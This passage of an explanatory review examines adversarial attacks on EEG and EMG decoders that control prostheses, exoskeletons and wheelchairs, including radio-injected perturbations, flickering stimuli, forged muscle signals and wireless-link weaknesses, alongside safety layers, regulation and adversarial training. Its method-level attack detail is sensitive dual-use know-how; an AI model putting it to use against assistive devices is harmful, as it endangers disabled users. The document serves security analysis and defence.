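| Nearest neighbours | 96.8 | 79.2 | 93.6 | 27.2 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional network | 99.2 | 36.8 | 76.8 | 20.0 | 21.6 |

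Seizures made up a fifth of the recordings, so a detector that labels everything a seizure is right 20% of the time. The lowest scores were exactly 20%, and Hossen and colleagues report that most errors were false alarms. The false alarms probably occurred because seizures are bursts of strong electrical activity and the injection adds activity. Missing a real seizure would be more dangerous for a patient, but Hossen and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether an attacker could cause that error on purpose.

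The attack is described as model-agnostic because it requires no knowledge of the detector, but its results depended heavily on which detector it targeted. Alpha noise nearly ruined the convolutional network's performance but hardly affected the support vector machine, and the 20 Hz wave did almost the opposite. Theta noise harmed all six detectors, though two still classified more than 60% of the recordings correctly. An attacker who knows nothing about the decoder would have to guess which waveform to send.

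These disturbances were roughly as large as the EEG itself, which puts them between Zhang and Wu's faint perturbations and a signal that replaces the EEG altogether. The team set that size in software, so the experiment does not establish how strong the interference would be on a real person's head. It does show that recognisable rhythms can pass through the air into EEG hardware, though imperfectly. An injected 10 Hz wave came out with additional frequencies, as expected from the squared term in the amplifier. Noise in a brain-wave band is harder to detect or filter out than a plain wave, because it overlaps with real EEG and lacks the sharp peak that a plain wave produces in the signal's spectrum.

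The injected waves resemble the simple pulses that Meng and colleagues used to trigger a backdoor. Wu and colleagues considered those pulses the most practical attack on EEG interfaces known in 2021. A decoder with such a backdoor might respond to a much weaker radio signal than one without a backdoor. Hossen and colleagues did not test this, because none of their detectors had a backdoor.

### What the scalp costs a careful attacker

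A voltage applied at one point on the head also reaches nearby electrodes. This limits an attacker who wants to keep the disturbance small, because they cannot raise one channel and lower its neighbour at will, as Zhang and Wu could in software.

*Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) models how a signal spreads over the scalp and requires the perturbation to look like natural EEG. Even with these constraints, the attacks succeeded more than half the time against a version of EEGNet that runs on a wearable device.

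Liu and colleagues tested a perturbation with the same waveform on every channel, which gives a rough idea of how much an attacker loses by not controlling channels separately. It did about half as much damage to EEGNet on P300 trials as a perturbation that could differ between channels, and it did none to ShallowConvNet in motor imagery. A real scalp is less restrictive because distant electrodes can still record different voltages, but a single radio transmitter may be almost as limited if it affects all the leads in a similar way.

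The attacker can make up for some of this loss with a larger amplitude, at the risk of being noticed. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025) tries to disturb muscle signals effectively while staying hard to notice, using a model of how a weak radio disturbance fades over one to three metres.

### Changing what the user sees

An attacker can also try to change the recorded brain activity without touching the equipment. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Stimuli* with seven people who wore a 14-channel Emotiv headset and played the video game Pong by motor imagery. They imagined throwing a ball with the right hand to move the paddle up and kicking one with the right leg to move it down. In the attacked version, the paddle and the ball flickered at random intervals.

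In a warm-up task, the ball stood still and the players had 15 seconds to move the paddle in the direction they were told. They scored an average of 6.3 out of 12 points without the flicker and 3.7 with it. In the full game, the flicker lowered the average from 17.1 to 8. All seven players did worse with the flicker in both tasks. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the flicker had no effect (*p* = 0.0003 for the two tasks together). That calculation wrongly treats each player's two results as independent, but the full game alone also gives a low value (*p* = 0.0013).

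Upadhayay and Behzadan also concluded that the flicker does more harm under time pressure. The evidence for this is weaker, because they divided the lost points by the maximum of 12 for the warm-up but by each player's normal score for the full game. Dividing both losses by the normal score gives an average loss of 41% in the warm-up and 51% in the full game. With seven players, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

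It is unclear why the flicker had this effect. The rhythm that the decoder uses to recognise imagined movements became weaker, which may explain part of the drop. Upadhayay and Behzadan expected the flicker to produce an EEG rhythm at its own rate, as in an SSVEP interface, but found none. They also considered distraction, but their measure of attention went up. A flickering ball may also just be harder to follow. Testing the same people with a keyboard would have shown how much of the loss was due to the brain interface.

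Encryption and electrode shielding do not prevent this attack, because the recorded signal comes from the user's brain. However, the experiment assumed that the attacker could change the game's display, which again requires access to software. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that flickering lamps could have a similar effect without such access, but they did not test any. The user would also see the flicker, but might mistake it for a faulty screen or lamp.

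The flicker made the players lose control of the paddle but did not let the attacker steer it. A similar attack on a wheelchair could cause missed turns and late stops, but would not let the attacker choose the route. Others have computed perturbations of the signal that reliably produce a particular wrong action, but Upadhayay and Behzadan leave open whether someone could compute a stimulus that does the same.

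## How vulnerable are muscle-signal decoders?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted EEG. Muscle signals are much stronger, so they are harder to overpower. A disturbance with a tenth of the signal's amplitude would be 1 µV for a 10 µV brain rhythm and 100 µV for a 1 mV muscle burst.

The difference matters most to a radio attacker. The false voltage that a radio wave produces in an amplifier grows in proportion to the transmitter's power. If the leads and amplifiers were otherwise alike, producing a hundred times the voltage would take about a hundred times the power, or a tenth of the distance. By this rough estimate, a transmitter that can attack an EEG headset from three metres would have to be within 30 centimetres of the forearm to attack a muscle-signal decoder.

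### Where muscle control is exposed

That estimate assumes the attacker wants to alter the signal from a strong contraction. Between gestures, the muscles produce almost no signal, and a much weaker disturbance may be enough to fake a gesture. Decoders that rescale every window, like the one in MIT's drilling robot, make this easier.

The simplest muscle controllers have no classifier and trigger a command when the EMG amplitude crosses a threshold. Szczesniak considers such systems easier to infiltrate than complex ones, because an attacker has less to understand. The white-box attacks on EEG networks are a reason to doubt that complexity protects a decoder, because an attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate its gradient without understanding how it works. Developers are also building neural networks into prostheses. *Prosthetic Arm Controller Based on the sEMG Signal and Deep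 Learning Network* (Le and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a prosthetic hand controller that collects EMG in real time for each gesture.

Muscle control is also fast. The P300 speller took up to 31.5 seconds to choose a character, while the MIT robot could accept a gesture from 150 milliseconds of decoder outputs. A disturbance may therefore need to last only a fraction of a second to move the robot, and the user has little time to notice it. However, people gesture whenever they like, and no flash on a screen marks the start, so an attacker would find it hard to time a disturbance that has to line up with the signal.

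### Digital attacks on recorded muscle signals

Neural networks process both muscle and brain recordings as tables of numbers, so the mathematics of small perturbations applies to both, but the tables differ in size. One second of signal from Meta's wristband contains 32,000 numbers. By the square-root rule that Fawzi and colleagues proved for linear classifiers, a decoder for this signal would withstand random noise about 180 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. For an armband with eight channels sampled 200 times a second, the factor would be 40. These figures are only a rough guide because neighbouring samples resemble each other.

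In a 2025 review of attacks on neural interfaces, Szczesniak found only one on a muscle interface. In that attack, Xue's team used universal perturbations, which an attacker can prepare before the user moves, against a convolutional network that classified gestures from EMG. The team computed the perturbations in the two ways that Liu and colleagues had compared on EEG, and both caused misclassifications.

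*Detecting the universal adversarial perturbations on high-density sEMG signals* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2022) covers the reverse problem of recognising such a perturbation in a recording. Other researchers have trained EMG networks with built-in limits on sensitivity and tested them with white-box and black-box attacks.

A different kind of attack targets systems that use EMG to identify a person. Such a system could, for example, unlock a phone or check that a prosthesis is responding to its owner. Szczesniak notes that if someone steals the signal, the user can switch to a new gesture, which is an advantage over face recognition.

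Kang, Jiang and Shull (2023), in *Synthetic EMG Based on Adversarial Style Transfer*, showed that an attacker may be able to forge a person's EMG signals from very short leaked recordings. Replaying a recording would be easy to detect because no two natural stretches of EMG are identical, so the researchers used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to distinguish them from real signals. The system learned a person's style from the leaked fragments and produced new signals with different content in the same style.

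The test used hand-gesture recordings from 18 people and three neural networks. The synthetic signals confused the identification models 99.4% of the time and manipulated them 91.5% of the time, which roughly corresponds to untargeted and targeted attacks. Unlike a small perturbation, a synthetic signal replaces the user's signal entirely, and these attacks changed the identity the models reported, not a movement. They would matter for a robot whose designers relied on the user's EMG style to reject false commands.

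### Radio interference against a gesture armband

ERa Attack, a method published in 2025, tries to inject a computed perturbation into an EMG armband by radio. Its designers assumed the attacker knows the decoder completely. They used projected gradient descent to find a damaging perturbation, kept only part of its frequency range and turned the result into a steady signal for transmission. The armband's wiring picks up the radio wave and the amplifier turns it into a false voltage, as in the attacks on EEG equipment.

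The steady signal solves the timing problem. Suppose that a perturbation contains a wave *a* · sin(2π*ft*). If the wave arrives late by a time τ, it becomes

*a* · sin(2π*f*(*t* − τ))

Its peaks have moved, but its amplitude *a* and frequency *f* are the same. An attacker can therefore measure the strength of each frequency in successive short stretches of the perturbation, average these strengths over time, and transmit a signal that always has this average mixture. Every window then contains about the same mixture, whenever the gesture starts, so the transmitter can stay on.

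Averaging discards the exact timing that makes a single-trial perturbation so effective. The steady signal can't reliably raise the voltage at the moments when the decoder is most sensitive to an increase. Like the universal perturbations against motor imagery decoders, it probably works mainly by adding power at frequencies the decoder uses.

The table gives the reported results for seven gestures, with the transmitter one metre away. The designers compared their method with random noise and with a fixed imitation of a fist gesture, modelled on the *Brain-Hack* attack. The last column shows how often the attacker's gesture would appear if the errors were spread evenly across the six wrong gestures.

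| Disturbance | Correct (%) | Attacker's gesture (%) | Attacker's gesture if errors were even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8 | – | – |
| Random noise | 75.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Imitation of a fist | 71.2 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| ERa Attack | 58.3 | 25.2 | 7.0 |

ERa Attack made the decoder wrong in 41.7% of trials. Spread evenly over the six wrong gestures, those errors would have produced each one in about 7% of trials. The attacker's chosen gesture appeared in 25.2% (25.6% in the paper's own summary), more than three times that rate, and accounted for about 60% of the errors. Random noise hardly ever produced this gesture, so the decoder does not seem to have been biased towards it already. The attack still steered the decoder weakly compared with the EEG speller attacks, and the decoder output the correct gesture more than twice as often as the attacker's.

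Random noise alone lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points, more than half the drop caused by ERa Attack. In Zhang and Wu's EEG experiments, random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation never lowered accuracy by more than about three points. The radio noise may have been larger relative to the signal. EMG decoders may also be more sensitive to noise, because a contracting muscle produces an irregular signal whose strength indicates effort.

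The effect weakened with distance. Accuracy was 52.1% at half a metre, 86.4% at three metres and 93.8% at five. With a stronger transmitter, accuracy at one metre fell to 38.2%. The error rate also depended on direction, dropping from 41.7% to 21.8% when the antenna was on the opposite side of the armband.

### Did anyone wear the armband?

It is unclear how many of these figures, if any, come from a person wearing the device. The work describes a laboratory in which someone performs gestures while a transmitter runs nearby. But it also describes the experiments as tests on an existing dataset of 350 samples, 50 for each gesture, and its results are based on the same number of samples. It does not report how many people wore the armband. It mentions fixed random seeds, which make a simulation repeatable but not a person's muscle contractions.

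Several of the numbers also conflict. The paper reports the same accuracy at one metre, 58.3%, for two different transmitter powers. The discussion gives the accuracy in the same condition as 39.5%, apparently mistaking the 39.5-point loss for the accuracy that remained. The paper limits the perturbation to 1–10% of the EMG's amplitude, yet reports a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 to 20 decibels, which corresponds to 10–32%. The perturbation's frequency range extends above 100 Hz, the highest frequency that an armband sampling 200 times a second can represent.

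The statistics are also doubtful. The work reports that the drop from 97.8% to 75.2% under random noise was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.152), but with 350 trials in each condition, a drop that large would almost never happen by chance.

The general finding is plausible because *Brain-Hack* had already shown that radio waves can inject false commands into working EEG equipment. The exact percentages are better read as estimates of what a radio attack on EMG could achieve than as measurements on a user. The designers call for real-world tests because their setup left out movement, reflections and other radio signals. They also expect an attacker who doesn't know the decoder to be less successful.

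### What an outsider can learn from the wireless link

The EMG signal is also vulnerable when the device sends it to a computer. Szczesniak built a muscle interface and studied this link for a master's thesis at Virginia Tech. Eight healthy people aged 19 to 25 bent the wrist inward (flexion) and outward (extension). For each movement, a pair of electrodes over the muscles recorded the signals, and a commercial circuit board sent them wirelessly to a computer. A classifier distinguished the two movements with 97.6% accuracy.

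Szczesniak first measured the board's radio activity with a separate receiver. The board switched between three radio frequencies while it was sending EMG, and used only one when it was connected but idle. Szczesniak concludes that this pattern allows an attacker to intercept the data. However, the receiver measured only the strength of the transmissions, and Szczesniak did not recover any EMG from them. Knowing when and on which frequencies a device transmits is a first step towards reading its data, but an attacker would still have to decode it.

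In the second measurement, the mean frequency of the EMG, averaged over the eight people, was 58.4 Hz in flexion and 64.5 Hz in extension. The difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01), as were the differences in two related measures. Szczesniak argues that an attacker could make the classifier report a movement by sending a false signal with that movement's frequency.

The data support this only weakly. The frequencies overlapped between people. One participant's flexion averaged 61.1 Hz, higher than another's extension at 60.0 Hz. In one person the order was reversed, with 60.8 Hz for flexion and 60.3 Hz for extension. The classifier also used none of the three frequency measures. Two of its features measured only signal strength, and the third, the total length of the waveform, depends on both strength and frequency. A false signal with the right frequency but the wrong strength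 at each pair of electrodes might not change the label.

An attacker also can't add a 60 Hz muscle signal to the EMG just by transmitting a wave, because the wireless link carries the EMG as numbers in digital packets. The attacker would have to forge packets that the computer accepts as coming from the board. Szczesniak considers this attack plausible but did not attempt it.

The thesis also proposes an attack with an impostor receiver, which might take over if the board lost its connection to the user's computer. The attacker could then read the EMG and cut the user off from the prosthesis, but could not send the prosthesis false commands. This attack was also untested, and it would have to overcome an obstacle, since the board normally connects only to a receiver with the address it expects.

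### How much thinner is the EMG evidence?

Research on EEG attacks includes perturbations for single trials, backdoors, and radio attacks on working equipment. New work is still appearing, such as *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* in 2026.

Szczesniak's review found only one digital attack on EMG, by Xue's team, and no attacks on the signal during recording, compared with three such studies for EEG. The review missed the synthetic signals that Kang and colleagues had used against identification models two years earlier. ERa Attack has since added a radio attack on EMG, with the uncertainties described above. None of this work shows an attacker moving a prosthesis, an exoskeleton or a robot arm through false muscle signals.

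The shortage of experiments leaves open how well an attack on an EMG decoder would keep working in ordinary use, but it is not evidence that these decoders are safer. Yang and colleagues found that EMG decoders can become much less accurate from one day to the next. Putting an armband back on in a slightly different position changes what each electrode records, so a perturbation computed from earlier recordings may also lose some of its effect.

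## When does a wrong label become a dangerous movement?

The attacks on muscle signals and nearly all the attacks on EEG produced wrong labels but did not move a physical device. How a wrong label affects a person depends on the device and when the error occurs. A prosthetic hand that opens by mistake is harmless when empty but can cause serious burns when holding a pan of hot oil. In their EEG study, Zhang and Wu described consequences ranging from frustration to an attacker deliberately steering a wheelchair user into danger.

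### Three failures in three machines

A robot can move when its user wants it to rest, make a different movement from the one intended, or keep moving when the user wants it to stop.

| Machine | Movement when none was meant | Wrong movement | Failure to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthetic hand | Opens while the user is carrying a glass | Lets go of a full cup when the user wants to turn the wrist | Keeps squeezing a child's hand |
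| Exoskeleton | Closes the user's fingers next to a knife blade | Takes a step when the user wants to sit down | Keeps bending a finger that is caught on something |
| Wheelchair | Rolls off the kerb while the user waits to cross | Turns towards the stairs instead of the lift | Drives on when someone steps in front of it |

The control design affects which failure is easiest to cause. *Evaluation of Switch and Continuous Navigation Paradigms to Command a Brain-Controlled Wheelchair* (Fernández-Rodríguez, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of driving a wheelchair by imagining a right-hand movement. Under continuous control, the user has to keep imagining the movement to keep the chair moving, which is hard to do for long. Under switch control, the user imagines it briefly to start the chair and again to stop it. An attack that hid the imagined movement from the decoder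 would stop a moving chair under continuous control, but under switch control the chair would keep moving.

Decoding errors can cause unsafe movements even without an attacker. *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)* (Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues, 2014) tested 12 healthy people who wore a motorised exoskeleton on the right hand. The exoskeleton closed the hand whenever the EEG indicated an imagined grasp. A green square told participants to close the hand and a red one to keep it still, each for five seconds. With EEG alone, the exoskeleton closed more than a quarter of the way during 45.9% of the red squares, and the largest unintended movement reached 62% of a full grasp. Witkowski and colleagues had set the safety limit at a quarter because most everyday objects are too small for the fingers to press on them at that point.

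Wheelchairs and prostheses also make mistakes in ordinary use. In *Brain-Computer Interface application*, healthy people drove a wheelchair using two mental tasks, with 72% to 100% accuracy. *EMG signal analysis to assess prosthetic hand failure during activities* reports that a commercial hand failed in 60% of recording sessions, though with only one participant, who was able-bodied.

### Only the user knows the right answer

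A wheelchair at a fork in a corridor has no outside reference for checking a decoded turn, because left and right are both sensible and its main evidence of what the user wants is the signal under attack. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign can compare the label with a map, the layout of the junction and the behaviour of other cars.

Other sensors can sometimes show that a command is implausible. If a camera shows a full glass in a prosthetic hand and no table beneath it, the software could block a command to open the hand. But the user may be passing the glass to someone. The stricter the software is about such cases, the more often it will block commands the user intended.

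That leaves the user as the only reliable check. This check works only if the user notices the mistake in time and can intervene through a channel the attacker is not also disturbing.

### Why a majority vote can help the attacker

Many systems wait until several windows agree before they move the robot. Suppose a decoder gives a wrong label in a share *p* of windows, the errors are independent, and all the wrong windows give the same label. The probability that at least three of five windows are wrong is

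10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

With *p* = 5%, this comes to about 0.12%, so voting cuts the error rate roughly fortyfold. But if an attacker can force a chosen label in 60% of windows, the same formula gives that label a 68% chance of winning the vote, because voting favors whichever label is more common.

The table also includes stricter rules. Its last column assumes that the attack either works in all five windows or in none of them.

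| Windows that must agree | False command from ordinary errors (%) | Genuine command accepted (%) | Attack succeeds, windows independent (%) | Attack succeeds, windows all alike (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One window, no vote | 5 | 95 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12 | 99.9 | 68 | 60 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003 | 97.7 | 34 | 60 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003 | 77.4 | 8 | 60 |

Requiring all five windows to agree looks effective against an attack that succeeds or fails independently in each window, although it also blocks almost a quarter of the user's own commands. It gives no protection if the attack succeeds in either all five windows or none. A steady radio signal or a universal perturbation is probably closer to the second case, because the same disturbance acts on every window and the user's state hardly changes between them.

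Ordinary errors are not fully independent either, since consecutive windows usually overlap. The MIT drilling robot based its vote on twelve outputs, and the oldest and newest shared almost 90% of their signal. The 0.12% figure is therefore optimistic for such a system even without an attack.

Voting still helps against a weak attack. If the attacker's label appears in 30% of independent windows, it wins a three-of-five vote only 16% of the time. But repetition helps a strong attack. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the P300 speller, they succeeded more often with extra rounds of flashes.

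### How far a wheelchair travels before the user can correct it

After a false command, the chair keeps going while the user notices the mistake, while the system decodes the correction, and while the brakes work. At a speed *v*, the distance is

*d* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *t*₁ is the time to notice, *t*₂ the time to give and decode a stop command, and *a* the deceleration. *Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface* notes that some EEG wheelchairs have delays of several seconds. Take a chair that moves at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If the user needs one second to notice and the decoder needs three to respond, the chair travels 4.5 metres, which is more than enough to cross a pavement and enter the road.

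A switch that responds in half a second would cut the distance to 2 metres. Slowing the chair to 0.3 metres per second would cut it to about 1.2 metres, even with the slow decoder. However, the calculation assumes that the correction gets through. If the attack continues, the decoder may misread the stop command too, in which case the chair will keep moving until something else stops it.

Some designs shorten the delay by using a different brain signal for stopping. *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems* describes a wheelchair by Rebsamen's team in which the user chooses a destination with a slow P300 interface and stops the chair with a faster one based on motor imagery. This helps protect against a mistaken choice, but an attacker who can disturb the EEG may be able to affect both interfaces.

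### Confidence thresholds and the brain's own error signal

Decoders usually calculate a probability for each command, and the robot can ignore any command whose probability is below a threshold. This filters out many signal windows in which a loose electrode or a sudden movement has left every command with a low probability. Unlike such noise, a deliberate perturbation is usually made with methods that directly raise the probability of the wrong label.

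A confidence threshold makes the attacker use a larger disturbance, which can matter a great deal if the equipment is already at its limit. In the earlier example of a two-command linear decoder, if a score of *s* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for "right", a window with a score of −1 has a 73% probability of being "left". The matched perturbation raises the score by 2.8, to 1.8, which gives "right" a probability of 86%. A robot with a 90% threshold would not move, but doubling the perturbation raises the score to 4.6 and the probability to 99%, which passes the threshold. The stickers on the stop sign never gave the false label a confidence above 79%, so a threshold of 80% would have rejected it in every photograph.

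Error-related potentials could catch mistakes that pass the threshold, but they are hard to decode. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong movements but also flags 20% of correct ones, and that 5% of movements are wrong. In 100 movements, it would stop the robot correctly 4 times and needlessly 19 times, so users might well turn it off. The MIT robot's detector was worse than this in live use. An attacker can also perturb the error signal, because it is part of the same EEG.

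The muscle-gesture backup that DelPreto and colleagues built into that robot is more promising. Separate equipment recorded the EEG and the EMG, so an attacker would have had to disturb both signals in compatible ways to keep a wrong movement going.

### Does shared control protect the user or help the attacker?

Under shared control, the robot's own software corrects or completes the user's command. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that 27% of the papers it covered explicitly discussed shared control, mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly autonomous navigation. A wheelchair with a laser scanner, for example, can avoid hitting a wall whatever the decoder's output is, because the scanner does not depend on the EEG. This makes it harder for an attacker to cause a collision.

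A wheelchair's automatic controls cannot detect whether the chair is heading for the right room. In this respect, an attacker has less to do when a robot does more by itself. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), published in Nature Machine Intelligence, describes a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, in which a "copilot" program guesses the user's goal and helps them reach it. Three people without motor impairments and one man with paralysed legs used EEG to move a cursor and a robot arm. The paralysed man hit cursor targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot as without it. The study did not test attacks, but an attack that made the copilot guess the wrong goal could lead it to help move the arm there.

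*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains how the program works. The cursor copilot receives the cursor's position and the velocity decoded from the EEG. It uses these to calculate a probability for each possible target, then pulls the cursor towards the likelier ones. Most of the benefit came at the end of the movement. After first touching a target, participants typically needed 4.74 seconds to settle on it without help and 0.05 seconds with help.

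In the robot arm experiment, a camera located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The user steered the arm, and the copilot picked up a block or put it down as soon as the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a possible goal. When asked to put a particular block on a particular cross, the four participants together succeeded in 73 of 112 trials with the copilot and 25 of 112 without it. The paralysed man succeeded in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and none without it.

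The camera shows where the blocks are, but the copilot can infer which one the user wants only from the decoded movement. An attacker would therefore only have to bring the arm within range of the wrong block, and the copilot would presumably complete the grasp with the same precision. In a longer task, users could correct errors by putting a block back or moving it again. At the end, 93% of the paralysed man's blocks and all of the other participants' blocks were in the right place. Users could not correct an error such as dropping a glass in this way.

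The same system also has limits that would restrict an attacker. The software kept the arm within an area of the table about 45 by 62 centimetres and made it wait five seconds between actions. In some early trials, the arm could not move faster than 4 centimetres per second. At that speed, an attacker would need more than two seconds to push it from one block into range of another block 12 centimetres away, long enough for an attentive user to see where it was going.

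An additional check in those trials was less successful. The arm acted only if the block or cross also best matched the direction of the decoded movement. This twice prevented the arm from placing a block and once made it pick up the wrong block. The check would add little protection against an attacker, since the direction comes from the same EEG as everything else.

### Limits and stop switches outside the decoder

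Speed and force limits work without any information about what the user intends. A wheelchair and user weighing 200 kilograms together have 400 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second, but 100 joules at 1 metre per second. Halving the speed also gives people more time to react. The exoskeleton that Witkowski and colleagues tested took five seconds to close fully, so an unintended movement took at least 1.25 seconds to reach the safety limit.

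Limits on force and speed can make a robot less useful, and they do not prevent every dangerous movement. A prosthetic hand too weak to hurt a child's fingers may also be too weak to lift a heavy pan, and a limit on grip force does not prevent the hand from dropping a pan. An attacker who can reconfigure the software can also change a speed limit set there, so the motor controller has to enforce the limit and should accept changes only from an authorised person.

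A stop command needs its own route to the motors. In Witkowski and colleagues' experiment, participants could also reopen the hand by looking far to the left or right, which electrodes beside the eyes detected through electrooculography (EOG). With this option, the share of red squares with a safety violation fell from 45.9% to 10.1%, and the largest unintended movement fell from 62% to 28% of a full grasp. It hardly affected intended grasps.

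Eye movements also seem to be a faster and more reliable control than EEG. Crea, Nann and colleagues (2018) found that starting a movement of a whole-arm exoskeleton took an average of 1.49 seconds with the eyes and 2.75 seconds with EEG, with false alarm rates of 5.7% and 17.0% respectively. In *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020) tested the veto using on-screen exoskeletons with eight healthy people and four people with paralysis of the arms and legs. All but one of the paralysed participants could stop unintended movements within two seconds, the time a hand took to close.

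None of these experiments included an attacker. The eye signal, like the EEG, is a voltage between electrodes, and Nann and colleagues recorded both with the same wireless amplifier, so a radio attack might disturb both. Hiding an eye movement would probably be harder than hiding a brain rhythm, because the eye signal is much larger.

A mechanical switch or an air-pressure sensor avoids this weakness. *Challenges in clinical applications of brain computer interfaces* describes wheelchairs that users steer by blowing into or sucking on a tube, with strong pressure for forward and backward and light pressure for turning. Some people with injuries very high in the spine, who are among those who might need a brain interface, cannot reliably produce two distinct levels of pressure. A stop command requires only one level, so some of them may be able to give it. For others, a carer would have to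 hold the switch.

Engineers also have to decide what "stop" should do. A wheelchair can usually brake, while a leg exoskeleton that freezes in mid-step may make its user fall. A robotic hand should keep its grip if it is holding a glass but open if it is squeezing someone's fingers.

### Few robot tests and no known victims

No publicly known attack on an EMG or EEG decoder has injured its user. Few experiments have tested such attacks on moving machines. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues crashed a drone using false brain signals, but no published experiment has done the same to a wheelchair, an exoskeleton or a prosthesis while a person was using it.

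Attacks on camera-guided robots give some idea of what a wrong label could cause. *ANNIE* (2025) describes an attack on a robot arm trained to cut an apple with a knife. In 4 of 10 trials, the attack made the arm point the knife at a nearby person and move toward them. The team computed the attack on recorded images and movements and then replayed the result on the robot, so this was not a live attack on its camera.

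Radio waves have made wheelchairs move without a decoder or an attacker. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to manufacturers that it had received many reports of erratic, unintended wheelchair movements, some of which caused serious injuries. It could not determine how many were due to radio interference, but its tests convinced it that interference was one cause. According to Medtech Insight, a trade publication, the FDA found that wheels moved consistently in a field of about 10 volts per metre, which a police walkie-talkie can produce more than three feet (about 90 centimetres) away.

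The FDA asked manufacturers to make their chairs withstand fields of 20 volts per metre. It also warned that any accessory could make a chair more susceptible, and that there was no easy way to evaluate the effect. An EEG headset, with its leads and amplifier, would be such an accessory and far more sensitive than a joystick.

Deliberate attacks have so far targeted easier entry points than the decoder. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Expose WHILL Wheelchair Safety Risks via Remote Hacking* reports on two models of electric wheelchair that accepted Bluetooth connections without checking who was connecting. Researchers from QED Secure Solutions steered a chair with a keyboard and a game controller and overrode its speed limits. In a video, they drove one off a flight of stairs at high speed. The manufacturer issued a patch in late December 2025, but the researchers had not been able to test it.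 In January 2026, the vulnerability record at GCVE (2026) listed no known exploitation.

Securelist's *How to Attack and Defend a Prosthetic Arm*, a Kaspersky investigation of a commercial product, found serious flaws in the manufacturer's cloud service, where an attacker could read the passwords of all accounts.

### What the rules require

QED's co-founder Billy Rios told SecurityWeek that the wheelchairs had FDA clearance although they lacked strong authentication, encryption and signed firmware. US law later became stricter. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers who apply to market a connected medical device to show that it is designed to be secure. They must also provide a list of its software components, a plan for finding and disclosing vulnerabilities, and a process for supplying patches. The FDA's guidance counts Bluetooth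 as a connection. Devices cleared on older applications can stay on the market without meeting these requirements.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art in information security and to specify minimum security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. Like the American law, it applies mainly to networks and software. Neither law requires a test in which someone disturbs the voltage at the electrodes.

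Regulators have begun to address attacks on the decoder itself. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on devices that use AI lists manipulated inputs and poisoned training data among the threats manufacturers should consider. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against both, where appropriate. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an independent body, but the requirement will apply to them in August 2027 at the earliest. The Act does not specify how large a perturbation a device has to withstand.

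## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Speed limits and independent stop switches limit the harm from a wrong command. Other defences are meant to prevent wrong commands, mostly by changing the decoder's training or by rejecting suspicious signals. Researchers have tested these defences almost entirely on recordings, without a live user or a moving robot.

### Training on the worst case

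Adversarial training teaches a decoder to classify perturbed trials correctly. It looks for the decoder parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ ε of *J*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss *J* the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch, the software computes a perturbation for every trial against the current decoder, then adjusts the parameters to classify the perturbed trials correctly. Training with one-step perturbations takes about twice as much computation as normal training, and using ten steps of projected gradient descent takes about eleven times as much.

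Adversarial training usually also lowers accuracy on clean signals. Suppose a decoder has 5,632 independent inputs that each average +0.02 for "right" and −0.02 for "left", with a standard deviation of 1. Each input alone is almost useless, but a decoder that adds them is correct 93% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.05 can shift every average of +0.02 to −0.03, which cuts accuracy to about 1%.

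Suppose the decoder also has one stronger input, which averages +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left". A decoder that uses only this input is right 69% of the time without an attack and 67% with one. Adversarial training makes the decoder rely more on the strong input and less on the weak ones, which lowers its accuracy on clean signals by 24 percentage points. EEG decoders are likely to lose accuracy in this way because much of their information is weak and spread over many channels and moments.

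*Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested five versions of adversarial training on three EEG datasets. The plain version was promising, but refinements that help image classifiers did not bring the same benefit for EEG. *Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and Wu, 2023) compared adversarial training with other defences.

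### Aligning each user's signals first

EEG differs between people in its strength and in how the channels vary together. Euclidean alignment removes part of this difference before the decoder sees the signal. For each user, the software averages the covariance matrices of *n* trials,

*R* = (*x*₁*x*₁ᵀ + … + *x*ₙ*x*ₙᵀ) / *n*

and replaces every trial *x*ᵢ with *R*^(−1/2)*x*ᵢ. Each user's average covariance then becomes the identity matrix. In other words, all channels have the same average power and, on average, no correlation with each other. The calculation needs no labels, so it also works for a new user, but it does need enough trials to estimate *R*.

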